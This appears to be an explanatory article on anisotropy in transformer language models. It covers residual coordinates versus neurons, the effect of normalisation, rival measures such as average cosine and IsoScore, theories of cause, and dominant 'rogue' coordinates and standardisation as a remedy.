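# Anisotropic activations in transformers, and how to tell a selective neuron from one that is always strongly active

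## The residual stream, neurons and the meaning of anisotropy

A transformer language model, the type of neural network behind GPT and Llama, turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and transforms them in a series of layers. Each vector corresponds to an arrow in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The arrows for unrelated words tend to point in similar directions, whereas they would point in unrelated directions if the model used the space evenly. A few of the numbers in each vector also tend to be far larger than the rest. This unevenness is called anisotropy. Researchers disagree about what it consists of, what causes it and whether it is useful to the model.

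One popular way to study a language model is to look for single units that respond to something a person can recognise, such as French text or legal prose. A large value on French text is not enough to show that a unit detects French, because some units have large values on nearly any text. To tell these units from detectors, one needs to know what the units are and what the values inside a model normally look like.

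### Tokens, layers and neurons

The model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one in a table. It then keeps one running vector per token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and describes it as the sum of the starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and writes to it by adding its result. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer adds the opposite. The value of the stream at a given token and layer is a hidden state, and a single entry of it is a residual coordinate. Small models have a few hundred coordinates, and large ones have up to tens of thousands.

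A transformer alternates between two kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head computes a query vector and compares it with the key vectors of that token and every earlier one. The softmax function turns the match scores into weights that add up to one. The head then takes the weighted average of those tokens' value vectors, multiplies it by another matrix, and adds the result to the token's residual stream.

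An MLP layer (for multilayer perceptron; many papers say feed-forward layer) handles each token separately, and this is where the neurons are. A plain neuron computes a single number, its activation:

a = σ(w·x + b)

Here x is the token's vector as the layer receives it, w is the neuron's list of input weights and b is a constant. The function σ lets positive values through and reduces negative ones to zero or close to it. The layer then multiplies a by the neuron's vector of output weights and adds the product to the residual stream. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) found that about 60% to 80% of the inputs to σ were negative in most of the small image and text networks they trained. So an ordinary neuron is off, or nearly off, much of the time, which makes one that is always on worth examining.

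Most current open models use a gated neuron instead, usually the SwiGLU kind:

a = SiLU(w_gate·x)(w_up·x), where SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z))

A gated neuron has two lists of input weights and multiplies two readings of the same vector. Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that such a neuron can therefore be strongly active in either direction. If w_gate·x is 3 and w_up·x is 4, the activation is about 11.4. If w_up·x is −4 instead, the activation is about −11.4, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The sign is arbitrary, since flipping the signs of both w_up and the output weights leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Ranking texts by a gated neuron's highest activation can therefore miss its strongest responses, which may be negative. Doubling the input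 vector also roughly quadruples a gated neuron's activation, whereas it would only roughly double a plain neuron's.

Many recent models split each MLP layer into "experts" and send each token to only a few of them, which complicates the count of neurons. DeepSeek V3, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses nine for each token (Raschka, 2025, *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*). In such a model, most neurons have no activation on most tokens, so a neuron's average activation depends partly on which tokens reach it.

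### A residual coordinate is not a neuron

Many papers call both "neurons", which causes serious confusion because they have almost nothing in common except that each is a number.

A neuron belongs to a single MLP layer, which computes the neuron's activation from the current residual vector and uses it once. A residual coordinate runs through the whole model and accumulates contributions from every layer. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates.

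The deeper difference is in how far we can expect a single number to have a meaning of its own. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole residual stream, adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before. The rotation would spread the old coordinate 138 over all the coordinates, so the architecture gives almost no reason for coordinate 138 to stand for anything by itself. (LayerNorm, described below, is a small exception, because it treats one fixed direction differently from the others.) This also makes very large residual coordinates puzzling, since the architecture gives no obvious reason for some coordinates to be much larger than others. One can't rotate the neurons of an MLP layer in the same way, because σ acts on each of them separately and a rotation would change the result. That is some reason to hope that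 a single neuron has a meaning of its own, but it doesn't guarantee it.

The residual stream is no longer always one vector per token. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that keeps several parallel vectors per token and mixes them with learned weights. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined the four streams of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found that they point in distinct directions and that a typical layer effectively uses about two of them. Anyone measuring anisotropy in such a model would have to say which stream they measured.

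### What normalisation removes, and what it leaves

The residual stream is a running sum, so its vectors tend to get longer with depth. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) found this growth in seven models run on a million tokens of Wikipedia, and it was extreme in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. As a result, a raw value of 20 can be very large for an early layer but ordinary for a late one.

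Most models cope by normalising a copy of the vector before each layer reads it, an arrangement known as pre-norm:

h ← h + F(Norm(h))

F is the attention or MLP layer, and the x in the neuron formulas above is Norm(h). The normalisation does not rescale the stream itself. Raschka notes that OLMo 2 instead normalises after the layer, and Gemma 3 normalises both before and after it.

The usual choice of Norm today is RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper substitute for the older LayerNorm. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write it in its simplest form:

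RMSNorm(h) = √d · h/‖h‖

where d is the number of coordinates and ‖h‖ is the length of the vector. Every vector comes out with length √d and with its direction unchanged. A learned scale for each coordinate follows, but one can fold that into the weights of the next layer.

Before rescaling, LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates from each one. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this subtraction as removing the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), after which the division rescales the remainder to length √d. Gupta and colleagues found that this component is very small to begin with, even in models trained with RMSNorm, which never removes it.

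The part that LayerNorm subtracts is also called the "mean vector", which is easy to confuse with the mean that matters for anisotropy. LayerNorm averages over the coordinates of one token's vector. The mean that matters for anisotropy is the average hidden state at a given layer over a broad sample of text, and LayerNorm does not remove it. Suppose every token has a value of 50 in its first coordinate and values scattered around zero in the other 767. The average over coordinates is about 50/768, or 0.07. Subtracting 0.07 from every coordinate leaves the shared 50 almost unchanged.

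### Two different things called anisotropy

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, calls vectors isotropic if their directions are uniformly distributed. Cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by both their lengths, is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. We can measure a layer's anisotropy on this definition by averaging the cosine similarity between the hidden states of many random pairs of tokens. The average is 0 if the directions are uniformly distributed, and the closer it is to 1, the more anisotropic the layer is.

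Ethayarajh needed the average cosine between words as a baseline for judging how similar a word's hidden states are in different sentences. If pairs of words at a layer have an average cosine of 0.99, then two occurrences of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair, even though 0.95 looks nearly identical.

How far a cosine must be from 0 to matter depends on the number of dimensions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) plots the cosines of pairs of vectors drawn from isotropic normal distributions, and with 16 dimensions they scatter widely. In d dimensions their standard deviation is 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions but only 0.036 for 768. In a model of realistic size, an average cosine of 0.1 over a thousand pairs is already a clear departure from isotropy.

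In *IsoScore*, Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021) object to the whole procedure. They define a distribution as isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction, that is, when its covariance matrix is proportional to the identity matrix. Covariance describes how points spread around their mean, regardless of where the mean is. So a cloud of hidden states can be uneven in two separate ways. Its centre can lie far from the origin, which gives all the vectors a shared component, or the cloud can be stretched, with much more variance in some directions than in others.

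A little algebra shows which of these the average cosine picks up. Write each hidden state as h = m + δ, where m is the mean vector and δ is that token's deviation from it, so that δ averages to zero. For two random tokens,

h₁·h₂ = ‖m‖² + m·δ₁ + m·δ₂ + δ₁·δ₂

Over many independent pairs the last three terms average out to zero, and ‖m‖² remains. The squared length of a hidden state averages ‖m‖² + E‖δ‖², where E stands for the average over tokens. If lengths don't vary much, one can simply divide:

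average cosine ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + E‖δ‖²)

The term E‖δ‖² is the variance summed over all coordinates, so the result does not depend on how that variance is distributed among them. The average cosine therefore detects a shared mean but is nearly insensitive to unequal variances.

Suppose a vector has 768 coordinates, the width of the smallest GPT-2. The coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. One has a mean of 50 and the rest have a mean of zero. Then ‖m‖² is 2500, E‖δ‖² is 768, and the average cosine is about 2500/3268, or 0.76. This space is severely anisotropic by Ethayarajh's measure but perfectly isotropic by Rudman and colleagues' definition, because all 768 variances are equal. Subtracting the mean vector reduces the average cosine to zero without changing the shape of the cloud. A mean of 50 is plausible, since Rudman and colleagues found entries between −32 and 198 in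 GPT-2's mean vector.

The cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so we can also split the 0.76 into each coordinate's contribution. In this example, the single large coordinate contributes all of it, and the other 767 contribute nothing on average. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) applied the same breakdown to real models and traced most of the similarity to a few outlier coordinates.

In the opposite case, every coordinate averages zero, but one has a variance of 2500 and the rest have a variance of 1, all normally distributed. That one coordinate holds 77% of the total variance, so the cloud of vectors is shaped like a needle. Many pairs of vectors point in much the same direction and just as many point in nearly opposite directions, so the average cosine is 0.

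To catch cases like this, Rudman and colleagues built IsoScore from the variances λ along the cloud's principal axes. Their steps simplify to (k − 1)/(d − 1), where k = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is roughly the number of directions in which the cloud has substantial spread. The score runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a perfectly even ball. The needle has k of about 1.7 and an IsoScore of about 0.001, while the even cloud with the large mean scores 1. The two measures give opposite results on each cloud.

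Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, found the same split during training. They penalised models for a high average cosine to make the hidden states more isotropic, but the penalty moved the mean and had no effect on isotropy in the covariance sense. They also warn that IsoScore comes out too low unless the sample has many more tokens than the model has coordinates. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both measures, which seems sensible.

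The average cosine is exactly the squared length of the mean vector after every vector is scaled to length 1, which is why it essentially never comes out negative. The approximation can be far off when a few vectors are enormously long. If one token in a thousand in the example above also had a value of 3000 in a second coordinate, E‖δ‖² would grow so much that the approximation would give 0.20, while the true average cosine would still be 0.76. Sun and colleagues describe extreme values of this general kind, on a small number of tokens, as a regular feature of language models. Applying the approximation to the vectors after RMSNorm avoids this error, because they all have the same length and the approximation becomes exact.

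*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) supplements the average cosine with a "mean-norm ratio", the length of the mean vector divided by the mean length. When all vectors have the same length, this ratio is the square root of the average cosine (0.87 in the example), so agreement between the two is weak corroboration. The paper also averages the hidden states over each whole code sample before comparing samples, which leaves m unchanged and shrinks δ. With ten independent tokens per sample, the average cosine of 0.76 in the example would rise to 0.97 without any change in the model. Tokens from one text are not independent, so the real effect is smaller, but cosines between whole texts are still not comparable with cosines between tokens.

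If the coordinate that averages 50 with a variance of 1 has a value of 51 on a paragraph of organic chemistry, that value is by far the largest in the vector, but it would be about the same on a recipe or a page of tax law. Any information the coordinate carries about chemistry is in the difference between 51 and 50, which is smaller than many of the other values in the vector. A neuron with a high typical activation presents the same difficulty, because a large activation may carry information about the text or only about the model.

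## The view that hidden states as a whole crowd into a cone

When the average cosine similarity between unrelated tokens is 0.9, one natural interpretation is that the hidden states lie in a narrow cone pointing away from the origin. On this view, anisotropy is a property of the whole space, caused by some general fact about language, training or attention.

### From ELMo to current models

Ethayarajh compared three models. ELMo is a two-layer recurrent network, BERT is a transformer that reads the words on both sides of each token, and GPT-2 reads only from left to right. Ethayarajh took the test sentences from shared tasks on sentence similarity, where the same words recur in different contexts, and left out words that appeared in fewer than five contexts.

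In GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the vectors of random words was about 0.6 from layer 2 to layer 8, then rose steeply to nearly 1 in layer 12. ELMo and BERT also tended to become more anisotropic with depth, though BERT's second-to-last layer was much more anisotropic than its last. The only isotropic layer was ELMo's input layer, which builds a word's vector from its letters without using the rest of the sentence. Ethayarajh inferred that anisotropy is inherent in making vectors depend on context, or at least a by-product of it.

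At each layer, Ethayarajh used the average cosine between 1,000 randomly sampled words as a baseline and subtracted it from the average cosine between a word's occurrences in different sentences. The corrected figure fell with depth in all three models and was close to zero in GPT-2's last layer. Part of the GPT-2 result follows from the subtraction, because a cosine can't exceed 1. When the baseline is 0.99, the corrected figure can't exceed 0.01, however alike the occurrences are, so a figure near zero doesn't by itself show that almost nothing of the word survives in that layer. *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) restores the scale by subtracting the baseline μ and dividing by 1 − μ. If two occurrences have a cosine of 0.995 and the baseline is 0.99, subtraction gives 0.005, and dividing by 0.01 gives 0.5.

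High cosines still occur in newer models. The same paper found baseline cosines above 0.90 between unrelated questions in several models of the Qwen family. These cosines compare whole questions, so averaging over tokens may have inflated them. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) proves that this effect grows with the length of the texts. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) sampled 5,000 random pairs of hidden states per layer and reported average cosines of 0.86 for BLOOM-560M, 0.95 for BLOOM-7.1B, and 0.99 for both Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B.

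### How the training loss could push word vectors together

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, looked for a cause in the model's last step, where it turns a hidden state into a prediction. The model has an output vector w_k for each token k in its vocabulary. From the final hidden state h, it computes the probability that token k comes next:

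p_k = exp(h·w_k) / Σ_l exp(h·w_l)

Training raises the probability of the token y that really does come next. One step of gradient descent, with step size η, changes the output vectors like this:

w_y moves by +η(1 − p_y)h

every other w_k moves by −ηp_k h

At each position, training pushes the correct token's vector towards the hidden state and every other token's vector away from it. A rare token is almost always one of the others. Suppose the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the untrained model gives each a probability of 1/50,000, and some token occurs once in ten million positions. If its probability stayed the same, over those positions its vector would get one push towards a hidden state and the equivalent of 200 pushes away from hidden states. The parts of those pushes that differ between contexts largely cancel. If the hidden states have a nonzero mean vector m, the parts along −m add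 up, and every rare token's vector moves in that direction.

The pushes balance once the model's probability for the token has dropped to about its true frequency. In the example, the token's score h·w_k has to fall by about ln 200, or 5.3, relative to the other tokens' scores in every context. The formula has no separate constant for each token, so the obvious way to lower a score everywhere is to move w_k against a direction that the hidden states share. A shared direction is therefore useful for encoding which tokens are rare.

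Gao and colleagues analyzed the extreme case of a token that never occurs in training. They proved that, with everything else held fixed, if some direction has a negative dot product with every hidden state, the loss approaches its minimum as the token's output vector grows infinitely long in that direction. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states (the smallest convex region that contains them all) does not include the origin. For tokens that occur only rarely, they split the loss into one part from the sentences without the token and another from the few sentences with it. The first part dominates and is nearly the same for any two rare tokens, so under mild conditions their vectors end up close together.

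They also argued that LayerNorm makes the condition hold almost always. LayerNorm's output in coordinate j is g_j z_j + b_j, where the z_j sum to zero and g_j and b_j are learned. If we divide each coordinate by g_j and add the results, every hidden state gives the same total, Σ b_j/g_j. Unless that total is exactly zero, all the hidden states lie on a plane that doesn't pass through the origin. This is true but weak, because the condition holds even when the plane is extremely close to the origin. The proof also doesn't apply to RMSNorm, which has no constant b.

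Gao and colleagues found positive cosines between almost all pairs of word vectors in a transformer trained to translate English into German. By contrast, vectors from word2vec, an older method that learns one fixed vector per word, spread out around the origin. Adding the average cosine between word vectors to the training loss as a penalty raised the translation score (BLEU) from 27.3 to 28.4. Zhang, Gao and colleagues later proved in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling* that the vectors can still degenerate under certain conditions even with this penalty.

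The larger difficulty is that this argument concerns the table of word vectors, whereas Ethayarajh measured a cone of hidden states. Models with tied weights use the same table for input and output, but this connects the word vectors to the hidden states directly only at the first layer. Gao and colleagues take the hidden states as given in their proofs. The same loss could explain why the hidden states form a cone. It moves h by η(w_y − Σ p_k w_k), away from the average output vector, and if most of the vocabulary lies towards −m, that movement adds to m. This is plausible early in training, while rare tokens still have a sizeable share of the probability, but it doesn't prove that the effect is large in the middle of a deep model.

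### Whether self-attention favours a shared direction

If rare tokens were the whole explanation, models without a large vocabulary should be much less anisotropic. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot tested this in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* with models that read characters or bytes, including CANINE and ByT5. All had a clearly raised average cosine in at least one layer, and the models that also predict characters or bytes seemed to be more anisotropic than the others. Characters have uneven frequencies too, so this result alone doesn't rule out the loss as a cause. But the three speech models they tested had an average cosine of at least 0.2 in every layer, and most of the image transformers were anisotropic in at least one layer. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, were isotropic.

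Godey and colleagues then took a single transformer block with BERT's random initial weights and added the same vector to all its inputs. The average cosine similarity of the outputs was slightly higher than that of the inputs, however long the added vector was. As they lengthened the vector, the attention scores moved away from zero and the attention became sharper, with each token putting more of its weight on a few others.

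The algebra shows why an offset can do this. Write the hidden states as m + δ, as before, and let A = W_QᵀW_K combine the matrices that produce queries and keys. Up to a constant factor, the score that token i gives token j is

s_ij = mᵀAm + δ_iᵀAm + mᵀAδ_j + δ_iᵀAδ_j

The terms mᵀAm and δ_iᵀAm are the same for every j. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so a large offset can raise all the scores without changing the attention. The sharpening comes from mᵀAδ_j, which differs between tokens j and grows in proportion to m. If this term is 0.2, 0 and −0.2 for three tokens and the other terms are equal, the tokens get 40%, 33% and 27% of the attention. If m is twenty times longer, the first token gets 98%. Since the term doesn't depend on i, it shifts every token's attention towards the same few tokens, which is one possible cause of attention sinks.

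This mechanism is limited in pre-norm models because the vectors entering attention have a fixed length, so a larger m means a smaller δ. With the weights held fixed, the product of the typical lengths of m and δ is largest when the average cosine is 0.5, and at 0.99 it is only a fifth as large. An average cosine of 0.99 is therefore much higher than the mechanism requires, unless the weights grow to compensate.

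To see whether something similar happens in training, Godey and colleagues tracked the average query and average key of each attention head across the saved checkpoints of a BERT model. The two averages came to point in similar directions in the early layers and in opposite directions in the late ones. Their dot product grew in magnitude, and attention became sharper over the same period. Godey and colleagues suggest that the alignment makes sharp attention easier. But the average key can't contribute alone, because it adds the same amount to all of a token's attention scores. The alignment can matter only if individual keys also vary along the shared direction. Godey and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that they have not shown that sharp attention requires anisotropy.

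They also report that anisotropy does not always come with a shared drift, because in several models, including GPT-2, layers with a longer mean vector did not reliably have a higher average cosine. That looks like the wrong test, because the average cosine depends on the mean's length relative to the spread, and the spread also changes with depth. A high average cosine always implies a shared direction.

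### Exceptions in both directions

Some transformers seem to lack anisotropy, which suggests that it is not inherent to self-attention. In Godey and colleagues' own results, the hidden states of the image transformer MiT seem to be isotropic, and those of another, ViT, have a low average cosine in every layer. In *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, Machina and Mercer (2024) found a clearer exception among language models. The larger Pythia models have nearly isotropic embedding spaces, which Machina and Mercer traced to the final LayerNorm. Training had tuned it towards isotropy, which is possible because LayerNorm's learned constant b can cancel the mean vector. The earlier layers of the same models may still be anisotropic, so the finding counts most against the idea that predicting words requires a cone at the output.

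Anisotropy does not require attention either. ELMo has no attention, yet Ethayarajh found it anisotropic in every layer above the input. *Lost in State Space* (2026) ran ten sentences on unrelated topics through Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a running state. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, compared with 0.45 for averages of the same model's token outputs. The paper suggests that the states are so similar because every input enters through the same projection matrix, which biases the state towards one direction. Ten sentences is a small sample, and Mamba's internal state is not a residual stream. Still, weights that every input passes through could explain anisotropy in more models than attention could, since transformers have many such weights too.

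### Depth profiles and the choice of measure

Everything so far rests on the average cosine. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2023), in *The Shape of Learning*, used singular values instead. They put a few thousand hidden states from one layer into a matrix, subtracted the mean vector, and computed the singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on. The squares of these are proportional to the variances along the cloud's principal axes. Their score is the share of the largest:

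σ₁² / Σσ_i²

It is 1 if the hidden states vary along a single line and 1/d if they vary equally in all d directions. Like IsoScore, it ignores the mean. The two clouds from the previous section show how far apart the measures can be, and a third adds the rare extreme token, with a value of 3000 in a second coordinate:

| Cloud with 768 coordinates | Average cosine | Share of the largest direction | IsoScore |
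|---|---|---|---|
| Even spread, mean of 50 in one coordinate | 0.76 | 0.001 | 1 |
| No mean, variance of 2500 in one coordinate | 0 | 0.77 | 0.001 |
| As the first, with one token in a thousand at 3000 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.0002 |

In the last row, 99.9% of the tokens are the same as in the first. The average cosine barely changes, while the other two measures move across almost their whole range. If the mean were not subtracted, the share of the largest direction in the first cloud would be 0.77, and the score would measure much the same thing as the average cosine.

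Rudman and colleagues tested five measures of isotropy in six ways, including whether the score is unaffected by the mean and whether it rises linearly with the number of directions in use. IsoScore passed all six tests. The average cosine passed only one, which checks that the score stays the same when the cloud of points is rotated. Because they derived the tests from their own definition of isotropy, the failures show that the average cosine measures something else, not that it is useless.

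The disagreement is just as large in real models. Holmström and colleagues counted the principal directions needed to cover 98% of the variance at the layer where each model's languages overlapped most. OPT-6.7B and Qwen3-8B both have an average cosine of 0.99 and 4,096 residual coordinates, but covering that variance took 3,477 directions in OPT and 2 in Qwen. Hidden states in OPT form a broad cloud far from the origin, whereas nearly all the variance in Qwen is in a plane. "Cone" describes OPT well enough. It is hard to say whether it describes Qwen without checking whether all tokens vary that widely or only a few extreme ones do, and whether a few coordinates account for most of the variance.

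The choice of measure also affects the depth profiles. Razzhigaev and colleagues ran text from Wikipedia through encoders, which read the whole text at once (BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT), and decoders, which read from left to right (among them GPT-2, OPT, Llama 2 and Falcon). Encoders had fairly even anisotropy scores across layers, while decoders had a bell-shaped profile, with the highest scores in the middle layers. Ethayarajh's average cosine for GPT-2, by contrast, was flat through the middle layers and highest at the end. Both results can hold if GPT-2's middle layers have a moderate shared mean and a very stretched cloud, and its last layer has an overwhelming shared mean. A claim about which layer of GPT-2 is most anisotropic therefore means little unless it names the measure.

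Razzhigaev and colleagues also followed Bloom-3B and Pythia-2.8B through training, and in both the score grew and then levelled off. Bloom ties its input and output embeddings and Pythia doesn't, so this kind of anisotropy doesn't require tied weights. The researchers also estimated how many dimensions the hidden states occupy locally, using the distances from each point to its two nearest neighbours, which are closer to equal when there are more dimensions. Averaged over layers, this number rose early in training and later fell. During the rise, a single direction accounted for a growing share of the variance, so hidden states can vary mostly along one direction overall and still occupy many dimensions locally.

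### Tracing anisotropy through the gradients

Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, tried to explain how the stretching develops. Their theory starts from the observation that, in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models, the embeddings of frequent tokens stayed closer to their own average positions across successive checkpoints. The correlation between a token's log frequency and its embedding's distance from that average was about −0.5. The relation was weak in EuroBERT-210m (−0.2) and slightly reversed in EuroBERT-610m (0.1).

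They then assume that, near any token, the vectors lie close to a smooth curved surface with few dimensions. A small piece of such a surface is almost flat. Moving a distance t along it takes you off the tangent plane by an amount proportional to t². If the constant is 1/2, a move of 0.1 takes you 0.005 off the plane. The gradient of a weight matrix is the error signal multiplied by the input vector, so its part along the plane should scale with t and its part off the plane with t². The weight updates therefore come mostly from variation along the plane. They make the model respond more to that variation, which increases its share of later gradients. Frequent tokens stay closest to their average position, so the effect should be strongest for them.

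The derivation makes the bias plausible but does not prove it. Bernas and colleagues obtain the ratio of the two parts by dividing one upper bound by another, and an upper bound on the gradient along the plane does not rule out a small gradient.

The experiments compared checkpoints from the first 30% of training with ones from the last 30% in ten models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM2 and EuroBERT. For each of 24 tokens per model, the 4 to 12 directions in which the early activations varied most served as a stand-in for the tangent plane. The amount of gradient per dimension in those directions was divided by the amount in an equal number of directions perpendicular to them. Early in training, this ratio was about 11 at the input to EuroBERT-610m's first layer and about 1,200 at the output of OLMo-1B's first layer. It usually shrank later, for instance from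 21 to 1.6 at EuroBERT-610m's last layer, but it rose from 225 to 419 at ModernCamemBERT's first layer.

In OLMo's first-layer output, removing the chosen directions from the gradient roughly doubled the gradient's score on a variant of IsoScore, while removing the comparison directions changed it by less than 0.1%. Elsewhere the gain was as small as 1%, and in a few late checkpoints the score fell. A lower score is hard to interpret because IsoScore depends only on the sizes of the variances, not their directions. The score can fall even after the dominant directions are removed if the remaining variances are very unequal.

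Almost any theory would predict high ratios. Bernas and colleagues picked the directions in which activations vary most. Because a gradient contains those activations as a factor, it would be larger in those directions even if the error signals were random noise. The comparison directions matched the chosen ones in number but not in variance, so the test can't show whether the high ratios come from the proposed feedback loop or just from this multiplication.

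Their measurements of how embeddings moved between checkpoints are more direct evidence about the role of frequency. Early in the training of Pythia-1B, updates to the very common token "to" were 129 times more concentrated in its main directions of movement than expected by chance, compared with about 3 times for the rare token "generator". Taking the main directions from the same trajectories as the updates guarantees some concentration, but not such a large difference between the tokens. The theory subtracts a local centre first, so even if it is right, it could explain only why hidden states stretch along a few directions, not why they all lie on one side of the origin.

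## The view that a few coordinates create the anisotropy

A long mean vector can come from one coordinate or from all of them. With 768 coordinates, the mean vector has a length of 50 if one coordinate averages 50 and the other 767 average zero, and about the same length if every coordinate averages about 1.8. If each coordinate has a variance of 1, the average cosine is about 0.76 in both cases. In the second case, the hidden states form a cone whose direction depends on all the coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel argue in *All Bark and No Bite* that transformers look much more like the first case, and they call the coordinates responsible "rogue dimensions".

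### Splitting the cosine by coordinate

The cosine of two hidden states u and v is a sum over the coordinates i:

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (‖u‖‖v‖)

Averaged over many random pairs, each term gives one coordinate's contribution to the layer's average cosine. Because the two tokens in a pair are independent draws, a coordinate's expected contribution simplifies to

(E[u_i/‖u‖])²

A coordinate's contribution to the anisotropy is the square of its average value after scaling every vector to length 1, so a coordinate whose average is ten times another's contributes a hundred times as much.

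Timkey and van Schijndel ran 85,000 tokens of English Wikipedia through BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, a model that learns to predict the words of a text in shuffled order. All four have 12 layers and 768 coordinates. For each layer they computed the split over 500,000 random pairs of tokens, and they did the same for word2vec, which has 300 coordinates. The last column of the table comes from a second test, described below.

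| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share from the largest coordinate | Share from the three largest | r² after removing the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, input | 0.484 | 5% | 16% | 0.999 |
| GPT-2, layer 11 | 0.640 | 28% | 81% | 0.967 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% | 97% | 0.819 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% | 89% | 0.046 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% | 95% | 0.566 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.124 |
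| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.884 | 97% | 98% | 0.028 |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% | 8% | 0.998 |

In XLNet's layers 10 and 11, a single coordinate accounts for at least 99% of the expected cosine similarity between two random tokens. In layer 12, the largest coordinate averages 180, while the others average −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77. If that coordinate were 180 on every token, the average cosine similarity would be about 0.99. The measured value is 0.88, so the coordinate is probably far below 180 on some tokens.

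### A large mean and a large variance do different things

A coordinate can dominate the average cosine without changing which pairs are most similar. Suppose one coordinate is exactly 50 on every token, and the remaining 767 coordinates of two tokens have a cosine of c. The full cosine is then about 0.76 + 0.24c. Every similarity is higher and the differences are smaller, but the ranking of pairs stays the same.

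The needle-shaped cloud described earlier is the opposite case. Its average cosine is 0, but one coordinate almost entirely determines which pairs look similar. If that coordinate is 50 on half the tokens and −50 on the other half, two tokens with the same sign have a cosine near 0.76, and two with opposite signs have a cosine near −0.76, almost regardless of their other 767 coordinates.

To tell these cases apart, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the coordinate with the largest contribution, recomputed the cosine of every pair, and correlated the new cosines with the old ones. The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in the original similarities that the other 767 coordinates explain. It was 0.046 in BERT's layer 11 and 0.028 in XLNet's layer 12, so cosine similarity in those layers depends almost entirely on one coordinate. In GPT-2's layer 11, by contrast, the largest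 coordinate supplies over a quarter of the average cosine, but removing it hardly changes which pairs are similar.

A low r² is good but not conclusive evidence that a coordinate varies a lot. If a coordinate is constant and extremely large, the cosine depends on the straight-line distance between the other parts of the two vectors. When those parts differ in length, distance and cosine rank pairs differently, so r² can fall even though the coordinate never changes. The paper's figures for removing three and five coordinates are identical to three decimals in every transformer layer, which looks like a mistake.

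When Ethayarajh's comparisons were rerun without the top five coordinates, occurrences of the same word in different sentences were clearly more similar than random pairs at every layer. This included the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the full vectors had shown almost no difference. The full vectors already contained information about which word a token is, but the top five coordinates had obscured it.

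The dominant coordinates seem to respond to mundane properties of the text. Their values often fall into separate clusters, with full stops or the first token of the input in a cluster of their own. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the first tokens of two inputs have an average cosine similarity above 0.99, compared with 0.62 for pairs of tokens at other positions.

### Standardising the hidden states

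The remedy that Timkey and van Schijndel recommend is to standardise each coordinate over a sample of text:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i)/σ_i

Here μ_i is the coordinate's mean and σ_i its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean removes the shared direction, and dividing by the standard deviation stops a high-variance coordinate from dominating. The coordinate with a mean of 50 and a variance of 1 gets a standardised value of 1 on a paragraph of organic chemistry where its raw value is 51. Standardising does not remove correlations between coordinates, so the cloud of activations can still be stretched along a diagonal direction.

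They tested the remedy on four collections of human ratings of how similar or related two words are, with 4,577 pairs in total. Each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences. Standardising brought the models' similarities closer to the human ratings at almost every layer, the main exception being BERT's early layers. Subtracting the mean alone helped in most places but not in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the large coordinates also have exceptionally high variance. Comparing the rank order of the coordinates instead of their values helped everywhere, though often less than standardising did.

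After the correction, the late layers matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers or better. Earlier researchers had concluded that late layers lose general word meaning as they specialise in prediction, but at least part of that apparent loss came from how those researchers measured similarity.

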